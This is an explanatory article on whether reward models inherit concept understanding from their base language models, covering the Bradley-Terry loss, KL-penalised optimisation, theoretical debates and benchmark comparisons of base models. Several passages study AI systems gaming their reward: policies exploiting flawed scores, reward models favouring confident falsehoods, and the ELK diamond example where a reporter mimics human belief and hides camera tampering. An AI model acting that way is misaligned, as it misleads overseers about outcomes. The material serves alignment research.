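# Do reward models inherit the concept understanding of the language models they are built on?

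## How a reward model is made from a language model

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that predicts how much people would like the answer. AI developers use it as a stand-in for human judges, who could not score all the answers needed for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT and many later assistants, people compare some answers, a reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and a second model then trains on the reward model's scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained text generators this way, with 2 million generated answers to score and at most 60,000 human labels.

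Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so the reward model starts with what that model has learned about grammar, chemistry, politeness and much else. How much of this knowledge affects the score? And does a better language model give a score closer to what people intend, or one whose faults are harder to find? The answers matter because the model being trained with the reward model learns to produce whatever scores highly. As *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts it, reward models "quietly shape what our models learn to do".

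While Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a model to write text with positive sentiment, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Their labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so overnight the model learned to write nothing else. It did this even when the opening it had to continue was innocent, and the text stayed fluent.

### From predicting words to scoring answers

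A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, its layers compute a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. A final layer, the unembedding matrix, converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the developer trains all these layers to predict the next token across a huge body of text.

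Most developers then add instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the standard version, in which human labelers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on these demonstrations. Practitioners have traditionally built reward models on instruction-tuned models, according to Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, though this is not required. Ziegler and colleagues built their summarization reward models on a pretrained model without instruction tuning, and Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, allow for both. Here, "base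 model" means the language model from which a developer initializes the reward model, whether or not it has been instruction-tuned.

The conversion itself is a small piece of surgery. The developer removes the word-prediction layer and puts a reward head in its place, usually a single list of weights $u$ as long as the hidden state. The score for prompt $x$ and answer $y$ is the weighted sum

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y),$$

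where $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the last token, the one position at which the network has processed the whole answer. The proportions are lopsided. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, a hidden state of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A reward head for that model needs 1,280 weights, where the word-prediction matrix has about 64 million entries. They set the head's weights at random to begin with, so the first scores mean nothing. Everything beneath the head comes from the base model, and they gave the reason in half a sentence: the reward model "needs to understand language".

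The network then learns which answers people prefer by training on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one that a judge preferred. A language model typically writes both answers, and the judge may be a person or another model. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Training on these pairs usually changes both the head and the layers beneath it. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most common practice is a single pass through the data, because further passes lead the network to memorize it.

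### The Bradley-Terry loss

Judges disagree. InstructGPT's own labelers chose the same answer about 73% of the time. A reward model therefore needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability of preference, and nearly everyone uses one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It treats each answer as having a hidden strength and each human choice as a noisy reading of the difference:

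$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's choice, $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a judge prefers A. If the judge did prefer A, the loss is $-\ln 0.82$, or about 0.20, and training widens the gap a little. If the judge preferred B, the loss is about 1.70, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, between four and five times as strongly.

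The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and loss as scores of 2.0 and 0.5. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A raw score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, which is why developers usually shift the scores to a fixed average before using them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast scoring models, calls the score a learned preference or utility signal. It is not the probability that the answer is correct.

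The loss also depends only on which response the judge chose, not on why. If the judge chose A over B, the reward model can lower the loss by rewarding any property that A has and B lacks, such as accuracy, length, a friendly opening or a bulleted list. If several of these properties tend to occur together in the data, the loss does little to determine which of them the model learns to reward.

### What developers do with the score

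The policy is the model that a developer trains or selects to obtain high reward. It usually starts as an instruction-tuned language model, and it is a separate network from the reward model even when both were built from the same base model.

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to use the score. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system outputs the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy's weights over many rounds so that high-scoring answers become more probable. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, uses reinforcement learning with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model built on the language model Qwen3-8B. It collects no new human labels for this step.

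Left to itself, reinforcement learning can drive a policy into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they measure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. It is zero when nothing has changed. The policy then maximizes

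$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the model it started from, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave several purposes for it. One was to keep the text coherent. Another was to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid, since the reward model has learned only from answers of a certain kind. Distribution shift is the general name for a gap between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later, and here the policy's own progress opens the gap.

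This objective has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out in an equivalent form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how strongly a modest difference in score can affect the policy. Suppose two answers are equally probable initially and have scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The first becomes about 4.5 times as probable as the second with $\beta = 1$, and more than 3 million times as probable with $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta$ is small, a slight preference in the reward model can therefore determine nearly all of the policy's behavior.

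Best-of-N also moves the policy, in effect, by $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this measure to study how far one can push a policy before the reward model stops being a good guide. They compared the proxy reward, which is the learned score that the policy optimizes, with the gold reward, which is the reference score that stands in for the true goal. Human judgments would be the natural gold reward, but collecting enough of them is expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. This model labeled the preference pairs used to train smaller proxy models and graded the resulting policies. Overoptimization occurs when a policy is optimized so far that the gold reward levels off or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. "Gold" describes the model's role in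 the experiment, so if the gold model were biased toward long answers, the experiment would count long answers as good.

### Other designs

The scalar reward model described so far takes in text and outputs a number. A generative reward model keeps the language model's word-prediction layer and writes out a judgment, from which the developer takes the score. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that lists criteria, compares the two answers on each one, and then names a winner. Chen and colleagues warn that the model's written reasons may be a rationalization rather than the actual basis for its choice. If training checks only the final verdict, a model can pick its winner by length or style and then fill in criteria to match.

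An implicit reward model has no reward head and writes no judgment. Its score is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is large when the language model $\pi_\theta$ gives the answer a much higher probability than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. The idea comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains a policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model first. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out how close this is to the scalar design. Both can start from one language model and use identical data and the same Bradley-Terry loss, and they differ only in how they compute the reward. The scalar version reads the hidden state, while the implicit version reads the probabilities of the particular tokens in the answer.

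### What a reward model could inherit

"Inheritance" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

A reward head computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it can respond only to distinctions that the hidden state carries. If a working program and a subtly broken one produce the same hidden state, the head will give them the same score whatever its weights are. Preference training can reshape the layers underneath and add distinctions, but tens of thousands of prompts teach little about programming or medicine compared with pretraining. It seems more plausible that preference training mostly selects among distinctions the base model already represents. Cheng and colleagues assume this when they write that reward models "inherit capabilities from LLMs" (large language models).

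A base model may also pass on a leaning towards some answers. Preference data leave most comparisons open. A dataset about recipes and computer code does not establish whether a poem should rhyme, yet the finished reward model will give a rhymed and an unrhymed poem different scores. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and the one that training reaches depends partly on the starting weights, which come from the base model. The base model already gave one kind of poem a higher probability, and Christian and colleagues argue that leanings of this sort survive into the scores. It is not obvious how they survive, because the developer has removed the layer that produced the probabilities, but the hidden state remains, and pretraining shaped it as input to that layer.

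A reward model can also inherit factual errors from its base model, unlike a leaning towards rhyme, which no fact contradicts. Suppose the base model's hidden states represent a popular misconception in the same way as true statements. If preference pairs on other topics teach the head to reward truth, the reward model will give the misconception a high score, although no labeler ever endorsed it. The head has learned to reward the right concept, but the base model's version of that concept is wrong in places. Such an error could spread widely, because many reward models are built on a few base models. Ahrabian and colleagues found that in December 2024 about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, used a model from Meta's Llama 3 family.

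Some faults come from the labels rather than the base model. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarizing models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and some labelers apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The preference for copying came at least partly from these labels, and a reward model that better understood what makes a good summary would still have been trained to fit them.

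### Represented concepts and rewarded concepts

A represented concept is a distinction that researchers can read from the model's internal activity, while a rewarded concept is a distinction that actually affects the score. Either may differ from the intended concept, which is what the designers want to reward, such as correctness or following instructions.

Suppose a reward model's hidden state contains two clean signals: $t$, which is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and $c$, which is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hesitant one. Preference training has produced the score $0.2t + 1.5c$. A true, confident answer scores 1.7 and a false, hesitant one scores 0, so the reward model picks the true answer with a probability of about 85%. If true answers in the data mostly sound confident, the reward model will appear to judge truth accurately in a test on similar data. But a true,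 hesitant answer scores 0.2 and a false, confident one scores 1.5, so the reward model picks the false answer with a probability of about 79%, and a policy trained on this score will learn to sound confident.

In this example, the hidden state represents truth perfectly, but the reward barely depends on it. A score computed from the hidden state cannot depend on a distinction that the hidden state lacks, but it can ignore any number of distinctions that the hidden state contains. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, while the score has one. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) criticizes RLHF as practiced for compressing rich internal representations into a single estimate. *Features as Rewards* (2026) tries to avoid this compression by using a language model's internal signal for whether a statement is supported directly as the reward.

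The two properties also need different tests. To show that a reward model represents truth, a researcher can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to separate true from false answers using the model's hidden states. To show that the reward depends on truth, the researcher has to change whether an answer is true, keep its tone and length fixed, and see whether the score changes. In the example, the probe would separate the answers perfectly. A stronger base model might well represent truth more clearly and across more subjects, while the weights stayed at 0.2 and 1.5.

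## Theoretical arguments for and against a more faithful reward

If a stronger base model represents truth more clearly, optimists expect truth to count for more in the reward model's score. They argue that preference training tends to fit the labels in the easiest way available, and that using a concept the base model already has is easier than building a substitute. Critics answer that a model that represents truth this well will also represent what people mistake for truth, and that people's labels may fit those mistaken beliefs better.

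### Selecting a concept that already exists

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) compares human values with trees. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest would contain all there is to know about trees, but counting the trees in it would require a rule for telling which molecules make up a tree. Wentworth calls this rule the embedding of the concept. It would be very complicated for a molecular simulation but is simple in many neural networks, because a single neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, responds to trees.

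Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of an object that keeps only the information relevant to things far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in the bark, for example, has no predictable effect on anything a mile away. A network of limited size can predict more by using such summaries than by tracking every detail, which would explain why networks with different designs and training data learn similar ones. Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that networks trained for prediction also learn a simple embedding of human values. He has since narrowed this claim to the things people care about, and is less sure that it holds for values themselves.

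Wentworth argues that if a simple embedding exists, training on human feedback can select it, because a system can score well by using it directly. In a reward model, the reward head would only have to learn the right direction in the hidden state.

By a rough calculation, this might take very little data. Suppose the hidden state contains a million candidate distinctions. The intended one agrees with every label, and each of the others agrees with half the labels by chance. Each preference pair then rules out about half of the remaining alternatives, so 20 pairs rule out nearly all of them. If the labels are noisy and the intended distinction agrees with only 75% of them, about 200 pairs still give roughly a 99% chance that it fits better than every alternative. InstructGPT's labelers supplied many times more comparisons than that. However, the calculation assumes that the alternatives are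 unrelated to the labels, and much of the opposing case concerns alternatives that are correlated with them.

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, reaches a similar conclusion from practice. Developers attach a small reward head to a large model, seldom put much effort into it, and find that it works. Millidge thinks this suggests that a simple function of the model's internal states is enough to judge answers. He argues that because people write about their values constantly, a model learns them mostly as a by-product of pretraining. He adds that judging is usually easier than doing. For example, checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. He therefore expects a reward model's judgment to generalize to new situations at least as well as the policy's abilities. Soares (2022),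 in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues instead that capabilities generalize better than alignment.

Millidge's evidence shows that some useful judgment is easy to extract from base models, but it is weaker evidence about which judgment, because a head that responded to confidence would be as small and quick to train as one that responded to truth. The comparison with proofs has a similar gap. Checking a proof may be easier than finding one, but judging whether it looks convincing is easier still, and the reward model has to learn from the labels to do the checking.

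### Barnett's exchange with Yudkowsky and Bensinger

The same disagreement arose in 2023 over GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, had long argued that making advanced AI safe would be extremely hard. Barnett (2023) wrote in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make them somewhat more hopeful.

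Barnett's argument depends on a distinction between understanding values and identifying them. An AI could understand what people value and still lie about it or stay silent. To solve what he calls the value identification problem, someone must have an explicit function that measures how good any outcome is. He argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because anybody could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

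A reward model is an attempt at such a function. Stephen McAleese made this connection in a comment on Barnett's essay, arguing that because a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, it "should contain everything the pretrained language model knows".

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never doubted that a very capable AI could predict human judgments. He wrote that getting a concept into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into the AI's preferences. In his view, better predictions might be part of the solution to the second problem, but the lack of them was never the obstacle.

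Bensinger argued that wrong preferences should be harder to correct than false beliefs. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so training corrects it. In his words, reality "bites back". Nothing comparable corrects a wrong preference, since an AI that places no value on human welfare can be excellent at astrophysics. He also argued that an AI with half the right values is under no pressure to acquire the other half. A commenter called 1a3orn replied that reality bites back through whatever loss function the developer chooses. If an AI has learned never to lie, and the training examples include cases where lying is right, its loss will be high on those cases and it will learn the exception.

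1a3orn is right that training corrects a reward model's score many thousands of times. But unlike pretraining, which tests a model against text, preference training tests it against labelers' choices, so it never corrects a score that reproduces their mistakes. Yudkowsky's distinction also needs adjusting, because a reward model doesn't need to care about anything as long as its score depends on the intended concept. A policy trained on a perfect score might still not adopt the aims behind it, and much of MIRI's pessimism concerns that separate problem.

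Another participant objected to Barnett that calling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good would also be a short recipe for a value function, and nobody thinks it would make powerful AI safe. The reply was that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside an AI system can use everything the system has already worked out. This addresses the lack of context, but the answer "this outcome is good" could still be either the model's own best assessment or its prediction of what a person would say.

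### Reporting what is true or what a person would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this ambiguity in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment theory. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A neural network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. But to predict that footage, the network would have to infer, somewhere in its internal activity, that the tampering would occur.

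To extract this information, the developers add a second head, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to answer confidently. The reporter closely resembles a reward head trained on human preferences.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and reports its content. A human simulator infers what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. People can see what happened in the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They disagree only when people can't detect the tampering, which is when an honest answer is most needed. If the labelers make any predictable mistakes in training,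 the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them.

Christiano and colleagues accept that training may find the direct translator when the predictor is small, because the translator may then be simpler than a human simulator. It requires only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours, while the simulator requires a whole model of how people reason. But the mapping can grow as the predictor becomes larger and its concepts less like human ones, while the complexity of the human model stays fixed. Beyond some size, the human simulator could be simpler. It may be even easier to learn in a language model, since a network pretrained on human writing has already learned how people judge things, and the reporter can reuse that knowledge. Christiano and colleagues call such reuse "almost inevitable" if the predictor and reporter are trained together.

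Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that good predictors converge on the summaries people use. If he is right, the mapping should stay short however large the predictor becomes. Christiano and colleagues think large language models might instead do some of their reasoning in ways that have no short explanation in human terms.

They wanted training methods that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure, however unlikely. The human simulator shows that accurate labels and low loss do not guarantee an honest reporter, but it does not show how often training would produce a dishonest one. They considered it plausible that simple training would work in practice.

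### What the loss leaves open

A short derivation shows the same ambiguity in an ordinary reward head. Hold the layers beneath the head fixed and train only its weights $u$. For each preference pair $i$, let $h_{a,i}$ be the hidden state for the chosen answer and $h_{b,i}$ the one for the rejected answer. The Bradley-Terry loss over all pairs is

$$L(u) = -\sum_i \ln \sigma(u \cdot d_i), \qquad d_i = h_{a,i} - h_{b,i}.$$

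Only the differences $d_i$ matter. Now take a direction $v$ in which no training pair differs, so that $v \cdot d_i = 0$ for every pair. Adding any multiple of $v$ to the weights leaves the loss unchanged:

$$L(u + cv) = L(u) \quad \text{for every } c.$$

The data therefore cannot determine how much the reward should depend on $v$. Training does not determine it either. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is

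$$-\nabla L(u) = \sum_i \sigma(-u \cdot d_i)\, d_i.$$

This is a sum of multiples of the $d_i$, so it has no component along $v$, and the head keeps its initial weight along $v$. With weight decay, a common regularization method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the weight along $v$ drifts toward zero instead.

In the earlier example of a dataset about recipes and computer code, suppose $v$ represents rhyme and the head's random starting weight on it was 0.3. Given two poems that differ only in that one rhymes, the trained reward model assigns a 57% probability to the rhymed one being preferred. Training a policy to the optimum with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the ratio of the rhymed poem's probability to the other's by 20.

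A direction is rarely this isolated. If the base model represents rhyme partly along the same direction as politeness, labels that favor politeness will also raise the scores of rhymed poems. The base model's internal geometry determines how preferences spread to cases that no label covers. This is one way the value biases that Christian and colleagues studied could enter the reward.

A different problem arises when two properties always occur together. Suppose the hidden state has one coordinate for truth, which is 0 or 1, and one for confidence, which is 0 or 3 because the base model represents confidence more strongly. In every training pair, labelers choose a true, confident answer over a false, hesitant one, so the two hidden states always differ by $(1, 3)$. Starting from weights of zero, gradient descent produces weights in the same proportion, $(k, 3k)$ for some positive $k$. A true,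 hesitant answer then scores $k$, and a false, confident one scores $9k$. If training continues until the reward model gives each label a probability of 95%, it will give the false answer about a 91% probability of being preferred to the true one.

If the base model represented truth three times as strongly as confidence, the reward model would favor truth by the same margin. This gives the optimists a concrete mechanism. A better base model might represent the intended concept more prominently, and training would then give that concept more weight even with the same labels. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that truth would gain more prominence than rival concepts such as confidence.

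Real datasets often contain more pairs than the hidden state has dimensions, so few directions go entirely untested. But many directions vary so little across the pairs that one pass through the data barely changes their weights. Training the layers beneath the head as well gives the model even more ways to fit the same labels.

### When the raters are biased

Varied data can include cases where the true answer is not the confident one, but these cases help only if raters label them correctly. For example, in 90 of 100 preference pairs, one answer might be both correct and confident, and the raters choose it. In the other 10, one answer is correct but hesitant and the other is wrong but confident, and the raters choose the confident answer in seven.

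| What the reward depends on | Labels matched | Lowest total loss | Choice in the 10 conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 93 | 25.4 | Correct answer |
| Confidence only | 97 | 13.5 | Confident answer |
| A weighted sum of both | 97 | 6.1 | Confident answer |
| What these raters would approve | Up to 100 | As low as 0 | Whatever the raters would choose |

A reward based only on correctness matches the raters' choices in the 90 easy pairs and three of the 10 conflicting pairs. A reward based only on confidence matches the 90 and seven of the 10. A weighted sum has a lower loss than either because the two kinds of pair constrain different combinations of the weights. Fitting the easy pairs increases the sum of the two weights, while fitting the conflicting pairs makes the confidence weight larger than the correctness weight by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The reward model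 then gives the confident answer a 70% chance of being preferred in each conflicting pair, which reproduces the raters' bias exactly.

To match all 100 labels, a reward model has to predict which of the conflicting pairs the raters judged correctly. Perhaps the three they got right were sums they could check in their heads, and the seven they got wrong concerned drug interactions. A reward model that represents what these raters can check could then fit every label. If the raters instead chose at random in the conflicting pairs, no rule could match more than 97 labels on average. A stronger base model could represent what the raters can check even if a small one does not, so switching to it could improve the fit to the labels while making the reward depend less on correctness.

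### The premises each argument needs

Clean labels help the optimists only partly. If the raters had chosen correctly in all 10 conflicts, correctness would match all 100 labels and confidence only 90, which would rule out confidence. But the raters' approval would also match all 100. This is the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator. Breaking it requires cases where raters would go wrong and the developer knows the answer some other way.

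Christiano and colleagues think label errors are the easier part of the problem. A developer could have an AI critic point out how a labeler might be wrong, or recheck the few examples that most influence the result. Some errors would also be harmless if training already favored the honest reporter. They estimate that if learning the honest reporter took only 10,000 examples, training could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, whereas seven labels in 100 are wrong in the example above.

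Such an initial advantage would have to come from simplicity or prominence, and when raters err predictably, enough data erases it. In a rough model of training, each concept's score is its complexity plus its total loss so far, and the concept with the lowest score wins. In the example, each pair adds about 0.25 units more loss to correctness than to the raters' approval. If correctness started with a lead of 100 bits, or about 69 units, it would lose that lead after about 270 pairs. Gradient descent does not literally compute these scores, but the calculation shows why more data from the same raters can make the reward less faithful.

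Wentworth points out that any set of labels reflects the process that produced it as well as the values behind it, and that a good enough learner will eventually model the process. He hopes the labels are noisy enough to hide the details of the process but still good enough to pick out human values, though he says that labels meeting both conditions may not exist.

The example suggests that noise widens the window only slightly. If a fault in data collection reverses 30% of the labels at random, confidence gains on correctness about a tenth as fast as before, which helps. But correctness also gains its lead over irrelevant concepts only about a seventh as fast, so the developer needs about seven times as many labels to find it. Wentworth gave this step a 10–20% chance of working even if the simple embedding exists, and the whole path about 10%. He was estimating the chance of an aligned AI,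 which is harder to achieve than a somewhat more faithful reward.

A better base model makes many concepts simpler to use at once, so it does not settle whether the intended objective is simpler than the alternatives. One commenter on Barnett's essay argued that what matters is this relative complexity, given everything the model already represents. A model trained on millions of arguments between people may have equally compact representations of what is correct and what persuades people. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a preference for simplicity helps competence carry over to new situations more than it helps alignment do so, and that the main obstacle is not an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want.

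The pessimistic argument also makes assumptions. It assumes that raters' mistakes follow a pattern and that the base model represents this pattern in a form the reward model can use. Even a strong model might not represent it that way. Predicting what a particular rater would think of a long proof may take far more computation than noticing the error in it. If so, the model's representation at the last token might include whether the proof is correct but not whether the rater would approve of it. The argument also assumes that the policy produces answers on which approval and correctness differ. They hardly ever differ for spelling, but they could differ often for medical advice or large computer programs.

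### What the two views predict

Under both views, reward models built on stronger base models should match more human labels, so accuracy on held-out preference pairs cannot show which view is right. In the example, replacing correctness with the raters' approval raises agreement from 93% to 100%, while the number of correct choices in the 10 conflicting pairs falls from 10 to 3. The views differ on how reward models built on stronger base models will do on those 10 pairs. If selection works as Wentworth and Millidge hope, these models should choose correctly more often, even when some of the training labels are wrong. Experiments that train a strong model on a weaker model's labels test for this effect. If the pessimists are right, the models should stop improving or get worse wherever the raters' mistakes are predictable.

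Millidge expects reward models to generalize under distribution shift at least as well as the policies they score. As a safeguard, he also suggests assuming that anything unfamiliar is bad. A standard reward model does not do this by itself. It outputs one number with no indication of uncertainty, and it can give an unfamiliar answer a high score. The pessimistic account implies that the kind of shift matters. A change of topic should do little damage if correct answers still look the way they did in training. The score should fail when correct answers become hesitant, short or unfashionable, or when the questions become too hard for the raters to check.

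Optimization should magnify whatever errors remain. In the example, the raters' 70% preference for confidence in conflicting pairs produced a score difference of 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, full optimization multiplies the odds of a wrong, confident answer over a correct, hesitant one by about 4,800. Millidge accepts that a policy could find such weaknesses if it optimizes directly against the reward model without regularization and one network is much more powerful than the other. His view implies that a stronger reward model and a large KL penalty should delay overoptimization considerably. The pessimists can agree that stronger reward models will stop rewarding gibberish, but they would expect persuasive errors to remain.

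The views also differ about how easy the remaining faults would be to find. If the reward follows correctness imperfectly, its errors should be scattered, and a careful person should recognize many of them. If it follows the raters' approval, it will err where the raters do. An audit by the same raters would then favor the wrong reward, because they would disagree with a reward based purely on correctness in seven cases out of 100 and never with one based on their own approval. An informative audit would need answers established in some other way, such as by running the program or checking the proof mechanically. Even Wentworth concedes that if his favorable scenario came about, nobody could be sure that it had.

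## Reward accuracy across base models of different size and quality

Reward models built on stronger base models usually agree with more held-out labels, as both optimists and pessimists expect. The size of the advantage depends on the preference data, the subject and the training the base model received after pretraining. In a few comparisons, the larger base model produced the worse reward model.

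In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues studied how performance varies with model size in early work on training summarizers from human feedback. In 2021, Askell and colleagues proposed first training a reward model on votes from public forums, and found that this helped it learn more from a small set of human comparisons. Later researchers compared many more base models while holding the preference data fixed.

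### Forty base models and one preference dataset

Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models on 40 instruction-tuned chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained all of them on HelpSteer2, a small public dataset, and chose the learning rate separately for each. They tried two training methods. The first was the usual Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. The second was regression, in which the reward model learns to predict labelers' ratings of each answer on qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. They then searched for the weighted sum of these predictions that best matched people's overall preferences.

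Ahrabian and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs of one better and one worse answer. The score is the average accuracy over four categories: ordinary chat, chat with deceptively good wrong answers (Chat-Hard), safety, and reasoning, which is mostly about code. Guessing gives 50%. To check the labels, they showed doctoral students in the field 50 of the pairs that their ten best models most often got wrong. The students' majority verdict matched the official label for 98% of these pairs.

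Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best alternative in the same size group raised the score by 3 to 14 percentage points. The largest gain is partly due to size, because Google's Gemma 2 2B has more than twice as many parameters as the Llama model it replaced. Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B are almost the same size, so comparing them is fairer. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the reward model built on Llama scored 56.9% and the one built on Qwen scored 70.5%. The labels and the method were the same, so the difference came from the base model.

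With regression, the same two base models scored 77.7% and 80.8%, so most of the gap disappeared. Microsoft's Phi-3-small ranked second of the 40 with the Bradley-Terry loss and 30th with regression. How well a base model works for reward modeling therefore depends a good deal on the training method. Ahrabian and colleagues also saw more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss, and 14 of their 40 Bradley-Terry models scored below 60%. Some of the variation between base models may come from how prone each one was to these problems when trained on a small dataset, rather than from what it understood.

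With regression, all but one of the 40 models scored at least 89% on ordinary chat, but scores varied widely on Chat-Hard, where Gemma 2 9B scored 74.1% and the smaller Falcon3-1B scored 31.6%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so something about the wrong answers must have often led the Falcon reward model to rate them higher.

If general benchmarks predicted reward accuracy well, a developer could pick a good base model without training 40 reward models. Ahrabian and colleagues compared their results with scores on 33 general benchmarks, and many of the correlations were 0.8 or higher. The best predictor was ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, with examples written to fool language models. But the best models on these benchmarks were often not the best base models for reward modeling. Even among benchmarks that shared at least two of the top five models and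 seven of the top ten with the reward ranking, the researchers found poor overlap near the top. A correlation across models from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters mostly reflects the difference between weak and strong models, so it is less useful to a developer choosing among strong ones.

Combining two coding scores, a score on toxic language, a score on following instructions, and the parameter count increased the overlap by 18% on average, compared with the best single benchmark. Ahrabian and colleagues then estimated what text each model was pretrained on by measuring the probability it assigned to a million documents from sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia and books. Adding these estimates cut the average prediction error from 3.2% to 1.7%. This suggests that the content of pretraining affects the reward, though with so few models to fit, extra inputs can also improve a prediction by chance.

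### What instruction tuning adds

Later training can make the same pretrained model a much better or worse starting point for a reward model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Tulu 3, which it built from Llama 3.1 8B, at three stages: after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization (DPO), and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Ahrabian and colleagues used regression to train reward models starting from all three.

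In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with the Bradley-Terry loss and a harder benchmark. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The scores in the two columns below are therefore comparable only within each column.

| Base model | RewardBench, regression | RewardBench 2, Bradley-Terry |
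|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own version | 83.2 | 72.8 |

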